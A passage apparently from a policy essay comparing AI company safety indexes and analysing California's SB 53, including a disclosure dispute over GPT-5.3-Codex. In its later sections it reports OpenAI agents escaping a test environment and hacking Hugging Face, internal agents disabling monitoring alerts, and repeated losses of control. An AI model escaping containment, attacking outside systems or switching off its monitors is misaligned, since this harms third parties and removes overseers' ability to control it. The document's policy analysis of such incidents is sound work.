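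Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the scores partly measure how much effort a company puts into the index. They also found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, ranked in the middle. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, an index can keep companies out of the lowest ranks but can't raise them much higher. IBM, which scored 95, is an exception, but it sells mostly to other businesses, and such companies scored highest overall.

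The index may have had more influence through legislators. Wan and colleagues say the 2023 edition contributed to the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress, though this deserves some caution because they are describing the impact of their own work.

One member of the index team, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team says that it had finalised all the scores by then and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. It describes the index as annual, but the gaps between editions were seven and nineteen months, and the latest edition took a year to produce. In July 2026 the website still showed the December 2025 edition. The paper by Wan and colleagues, published in a journal in 2026, reports the same edition.

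### Grades from a panel

The AI Safety Index relies most heavily on judgement. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June, sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas, and gave it to seven outside experts. The experts included the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Each expert graded the companies in each area and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can examine the evidence but can't recalculate the result.

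Companies can take part by answering a 34-question survey on whistleblowing policies, outside testing and other safety practices that outsiders often can't see. The five companies that answered in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, also have the highest overall scores. Their answers may have given the experts more good practices to credit, or companies with better practices may have been more willing to answer. Answering also raises a company's score slightly, because it is one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which has more to do with its views than its openness.

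The institute publishes the survey answers with the report, so any new information in them became public because of its index. The survey is thus a smaller version of the transparency index's 2024 round, but the institute doesn't count how many answers were new.

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* came out in December 2024. It gave Anthropic a C and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+ each, according to an account published by the United Nations University (UNU). The July 2025 edition covered seven companies. The winter edition, published in December 2025, covered eight and is the baseline for the latest trend. Scores are on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

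| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 |
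| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) | – |

OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03 points, but that took it below 2.3, the minimum for a C+. A change that small is meaningless when the score comes from seven people's opinions. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek were more substantial. Since the winter, the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and the experts could change their weights, so some of the changes in scores may be due to the changes in method.

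Of the areas the institute grades, information sharing is the closest to disclosure. Google DeepMind's grade there rose from C to B- and Meta's from D- to D+, while the grades of the other six companies in both editions fell. Anthropic still had the best grade, a B+.

In the same edition, the institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model approached a dangerous threshold. Some of the revised pledges make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

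Meanwhile, the institute observed that the same four companies and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Some of the frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. The timing suggests that the companies were preparing for the law, but the institute didn't test this, and some of them had been revising their frameworks for years.

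A single grade can hide a weakened commitment when the rest of a framework improves. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the same edition that recommended the company reverse the retreat on pausing in its February 2026 policy. The panel may well have been right that the framework was better overall, but a reader following only the grade would not learn that one of its most important commitments had become weaker. A tracker with a yes-or-no entry for whether the company still pledges to pause without waiting for its rivals would have shown the change.

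Few other changes seem traceable to this index. Meta's improvement followed a more detailed framework, which the institute links to the approaching deadlines. By December 2025, Z.ai had told the institute that it was developing a plan for existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), but it got another F in that area in the next edition.

### Conflicting and outdated scores

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* described the project as unincorporated, unfunded and unaffiliated. He listed actions AI companies could take to improve safety, then scored several companies on what they had done. He replaced his first scorecard with a second in May 2025. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. Two weeks later, he argued in his newsletter,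 also called *AI Lab Watch*, that the companies' reports on their own tests mostly failed to support their claims. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, and no disclosure is known to have resulted from it.

His numbers differ sharply from SaferAI's. Google DeepMind got 20% from both, but Meta got 5% from AI Lab Watch and 21% from SaferAI, just ahead of Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that SaferAI rewards explicit commitments. Meta's framework describes in some detail how a catastrophe might happen, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion. AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute also count research and test reports, where Google DeepMind does better.

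Each ranking is reasonable given what it measures, but a company can quote whichever one suits it. Anyone who doubts a count of overdue trials can look up a trial on it and see whether the results are there, but there is no similar way to settle whether Meta deserves 5% or 21%. Assessments also keep being added, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) mentions another from the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2026.

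Keeping an index current also takes a lot of work, because people have to read the documents. SaferAI's researchers reviewed more than 100 pages of frameworks and wrote over 100,000 words to justify their scores. Their rating of Anthropic covers version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 and had published three further revisions by the end of May, so anyone who looked up its 34% score that summer saw a rating of a policy no longer in force.

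## AI disclosure laws and the first claims of a breach (2026)

The safety frameworks that SaferAI and the Midas Project graded in 2025 were based on companies' own promises. California turned some of those promises into legal duties with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). He had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, from the 2024 session. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower, with "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

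### What SB 53 makes checkable

The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which have trained or begun training such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates', in the previous calendar year.

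A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. These are extreme risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

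The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This partly addresses the complaint by Stelling and colleagues that companies revise their frameworks without explaining why.

The second public document is a transparency report, which developers must publish before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. Every developer of a covered model must give seven basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under the framework. A model card, which OpenAI and some others call a system card, counts if it contains these items.

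The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time.

Other disclosures go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and large developers must also submit summaries of the risks of internal use, normally every three months. From January 2027 the office will report on incidents each year, using only anonymised and aggregated information.

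Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so a watchdog can complain but can't sue for them itself. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. An American trial sponsor would owe more than $1 million for a single trial after 67 days of fines at the current maximum rate. SB 53 has no daily rate and doesn't explain what counts as one violation, so it is unclear how much a long breach would cost. The penalty section also applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that releases a covered model without a report breaks the law but faces no fine under that section.

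New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois will also require audits from 2028. Outsiders mostly can't see whether a company follows its framework, but an auditor could check. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under those rules, developers give much of their safety documentation to regulators rather than publishing it, so a public tracker has less to check.

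### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to Fortune (2026), chief executive Sam Altman posted that it was the company's first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, at which a model could remove existing obstacles to large-scale hacking. But the model was the first to pass all three of the company's tests: professional hacking puzzles, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and a complete attack on a simulated network. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it treated the model as High.

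Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy such a model until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". The dispute was about which safeguards this requires. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These are meant to stop the model itself from going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

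The system card describes cybersecurity safeguards "designed to impede and disrupt threat actors", meaning people who would misuse the model. These safeguards don't address the Midas Project's complaint, which was about the model's own behaviour.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53 and that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the intent in the system card. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. The company had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

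The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked that autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks without help. It added that a company should clarify any unclear rules before a release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI may have always intended this reading, but the reading depends heavily on something the company can't measure well. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published by OpenAI, lists long-range autonomy as one of the "Research Categories", areas for which the company was still developing threat models and tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed those categories but expressed concern that OpenAI had no real plan for models that undermine their safeguards.

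OpenAI also handled the two uncertainties differently. It applied safeguards for hacking because it could not rule out dangerous ability. It could not measure autonomy directly, but it left out safeguards there because indirect tests were reassuring. That may be defensible if the tests were good, but outsiders have little means of judging them.

The ambiguity would probably help OpenAI more against a charge of making misleading statements than against a charge of failing to follow its framework. These are separate violations under SB 53, and the good-faith exemption applies only to the first. A court might also ask whether the explanation in the system card changed the framework. If it did, OpenAI owed the public a revised version and a justification within 30 days.

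No court has considered any of this. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI transparency and safety, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There is no known official finding on GPT-5.3-Codex. The office may have written to OpenAI privately, as the FDA did to trial sponsors for years before it published its letters.

OpenAI responded to the accusation with a public explanation within five days of the release. The company specified more precisely when it thinks the safeguards apply, but didn't change its position.

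### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

The state took OpenAI to court nine months later over a different matter. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. In early August, a coalition of 15 states demanded more openness from the company, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

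California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, and Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* called the case the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks.

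The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the same two grounds. But the state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles conduct that SB 53 forbids. Although the case rests on older laws, a ruling on those points might show how a court would judge whether a developer had followed its own rules.

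The available remedies may explain the choice of law. SB 53 provides for fines, while Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts once the harm has happened. The only other category is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, which counts if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. There are no reports that the Hugging Face attack injured anyone, so OpenAI could argue that this law never required it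 to report the attack.

A disclosure OpenAI made in October comes closer to the last category. According to the Associated Press, the company had found that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Whether that was a reportable incident depends on whether the agents used deception and how much the risk rose. Even if OpenAI reported it to the Office of Emergency Services, the report would be confidential.

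The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports and would keep working with the Attorney General. Neither side's account has been tested, but if an office with subpoena power can't get a full list of incidents, a volunteer running a public tracker won't get one either.

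OpenAI had asked California in August to extend SB 53, after lobbying against the bill a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen their cybersecurity. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company selling AI control systems, said the added costs could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he also thought the safeguards might be needed. Required monitoring might well make testing safer, but outsiders could not check it unless the law also required developers to publish something about the results.

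### The four features of a trackable duty

The trial trackers depend on a list of cases, a deadline, a yes-or-no test and one responsible party. SB 53 is strong on the deadline and the responsible party, weak on the list, and uneven on the test.

Nobody has to register a model before training it, so a tracker would have to build its list from release announcements. This gap is less serious than it would be for trials, because a disappointing trial can go unnoticed, while customers know about the models they use. But the list would miss models that a company uses only internally. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released, according to CBS News.

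Outsiders also can't reliably tell which releases the law covers. Companies often don't disclose how much computation they used, and private ones needn't publish their revenue. The Oxford group faced the same difficulty with older trials. SB 53 partly accounts for this. By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

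The phrase "substantially modified" leaves a further gap, because each developer's framework sets out how the company decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. If a company calls an update minor and publishes nothing, a tracker can record the update but can't easily list a report as missing.

The deadline for the transparency report is easier to check than any in the trial rules. The report is due by the day of release, which is usually public, and the law offers no certificates of delay. A staged release is harder to date. Letting outsiders use a model counts as deploying it, unless they are given it mainly for development or evaluation. A preview for selected customers would therefore probably make the report due, depending on how they used the model.

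The 30-day deadline for framework changes is much harder for outsiders to check, because it runs from the day the company makes the change and the public sees only the day of publication. On a plain reading, a company could release a model under a revised framework a few weeks before publishing it.

The yes-or-no test works for some duties and fails for others.

| Duty under SB 53 | What an outsider can check | What takes judgement or inside information |
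|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Whether it is online and mentions all ten topics | Whether the approach to each topic is any good |
| Explain changes to it | Whether a new version has a justification | When the company made the change, and whether it was material |
| Publish a report at release | Whether it was there that day, with the required items | Whether the summaries are full and fair |
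| Follow the framework | Obvious contradictions between the framework and the report | Nearly everything else |
| Make no misleading statements | What the company said, and when | Whether it was false, material and made in bad faith |
| Report critical incidents | Nothing, unless someone makes the report public | Whether an incident happened and met the definition |

A program could do part of the checking in the first three rows, mainly by watching websites and saving copies. Confirming that a report contains the required items takes a person with a checklist, but two careful readers should nearly always agree. They may well disagree on the fourth row. The GPT-5.3-Codex report was published on time, and the dispute was over whether the framework contained a particular condition.

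The responsible party is the easiest feature to carry over. SB 53 puts the duties on the developer and has no equivalent of the national regulators who share the record-keeping for European trials. A tracker would only need to mark which developers are large, since the others have fewer duties and face no fines under the penalty section.

### Would a tracker of these laws help?

Supporters of such a tracker can point out that it would cover few companies. The Seoul promise had only twenty signatories, and not all of them would meet SB 53's thresholds for computation and revenue. The EU Trials Tracker had to cover thousands of sponsors, most of them obscure. Every large AI developer is well known, and Fortune covered the Midas Project's allegation within five days.

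A missing report would also be easy to establish. xAI broke only a voluntary commitment when it released Grok 4 without a model card. A large developer that did the same with a covered model today could be fined, and a tracker could name the company and the duty it had breached the same day. Like the FDA, California's Attorney General has power over the companies concerned, and he has now sued an AI company, though not yet under SB 53. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for safety who report a violation, so he could receive inside information that no tracker would find.

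The main objection is that each developer writes the standard it has to meet. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law asks companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. He thought this made a breach especially embarrassing. But it also rewards vagueness, since a company can avoid being caught in a breach by promising to "consider appropriate measures" instead of setting a numerical threshold. SB 53 allows fines for breaking a framework, but not for writing an undemanding one that covers the ten topics. A tracker that counted only breaches could therefore make the more specific companies look worse.

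A related problem is that SB 53 requires "summaries" of risk assessments but sets no minimum length or level of detail. A company could write one sentence on each required item and pass a mechanical check, much as sponsors on CTIS uploaded files with no results in them. Developers may also redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Someone tracking these documents can count the redactions but cannot tell whether they are justified.

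A mechanical tracker might also find few violations simply because the largest developers already publish system cards and frameworks. Most entries would show that the documents exist. That result would still be useful to regulators and to smaller developers deciding whether to comply, but readers could easily mistake it for evidence that the models are safe.

I think the objections are good reasons not to publish a single score.

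 They count for much less against a tracker that keeps the checkable facts apart from the disputes.

### What a tracker would have to record

An entry for GPT-5.3-Codex could look like this.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI, large | Company announcement, presumed revenue |
| Model and release date | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | Company announcement |
| Covered by SB 53 | Presumed | OpenAI said it complied with SB 53, but no outsider has checked the computation |
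| Transparency report | Present, 0 days late | System card dated 5 February 2026 |
| Risk assessments and results | Present for biological, chemical and cyber risks | A reader's check of the card |
| Framework at release | Preparedness Framework | Copy saved on the release date |
| Allegation | Required safeguards against rogue behaviour were missing | The Midas Project, February 2026 |
| Developer's reply | The safeguards apply only alongside long-range autonomy, which the model lacks | Statement to Fortune |
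| Official finding | None known by November 2026 | Public statements by the Attorney General |

A full entry would have a row for each of the eleven items that the law requires in a large developer's report, and another for redactions. The site's totals should count only the rows that record whether documents were present and on time. If an allegation lowered a company's total, anyone could damage a rival by making one. Fortune had to change its headline on the day it published Nolan's article, to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim.

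The entry also needs a saved copy of the framework, because the version on a company's website may have changed by the time anyone complains. The tracker would have to check for new versions every day and record the date each appeared. Totals should be counts, such as "four releases, four reports on time", since a percentage means little for a company that releases a few models a year. "None known" in the last row must not be replaced with a tick, because the Attorney General's office doesn't comment on investigations.

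Incidents need a separate list, since they don't always involve a released model. It could give the date of each incident, the date the public learned of it, and who disclosed it. Reuters reports that AI companies have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. These dates would show the delay for every incident that becomes public. They would not show whether a company had met SB 53's 15-day deadline, because the 15 days run from when the company discovers the incident and the report it must file is confidential.
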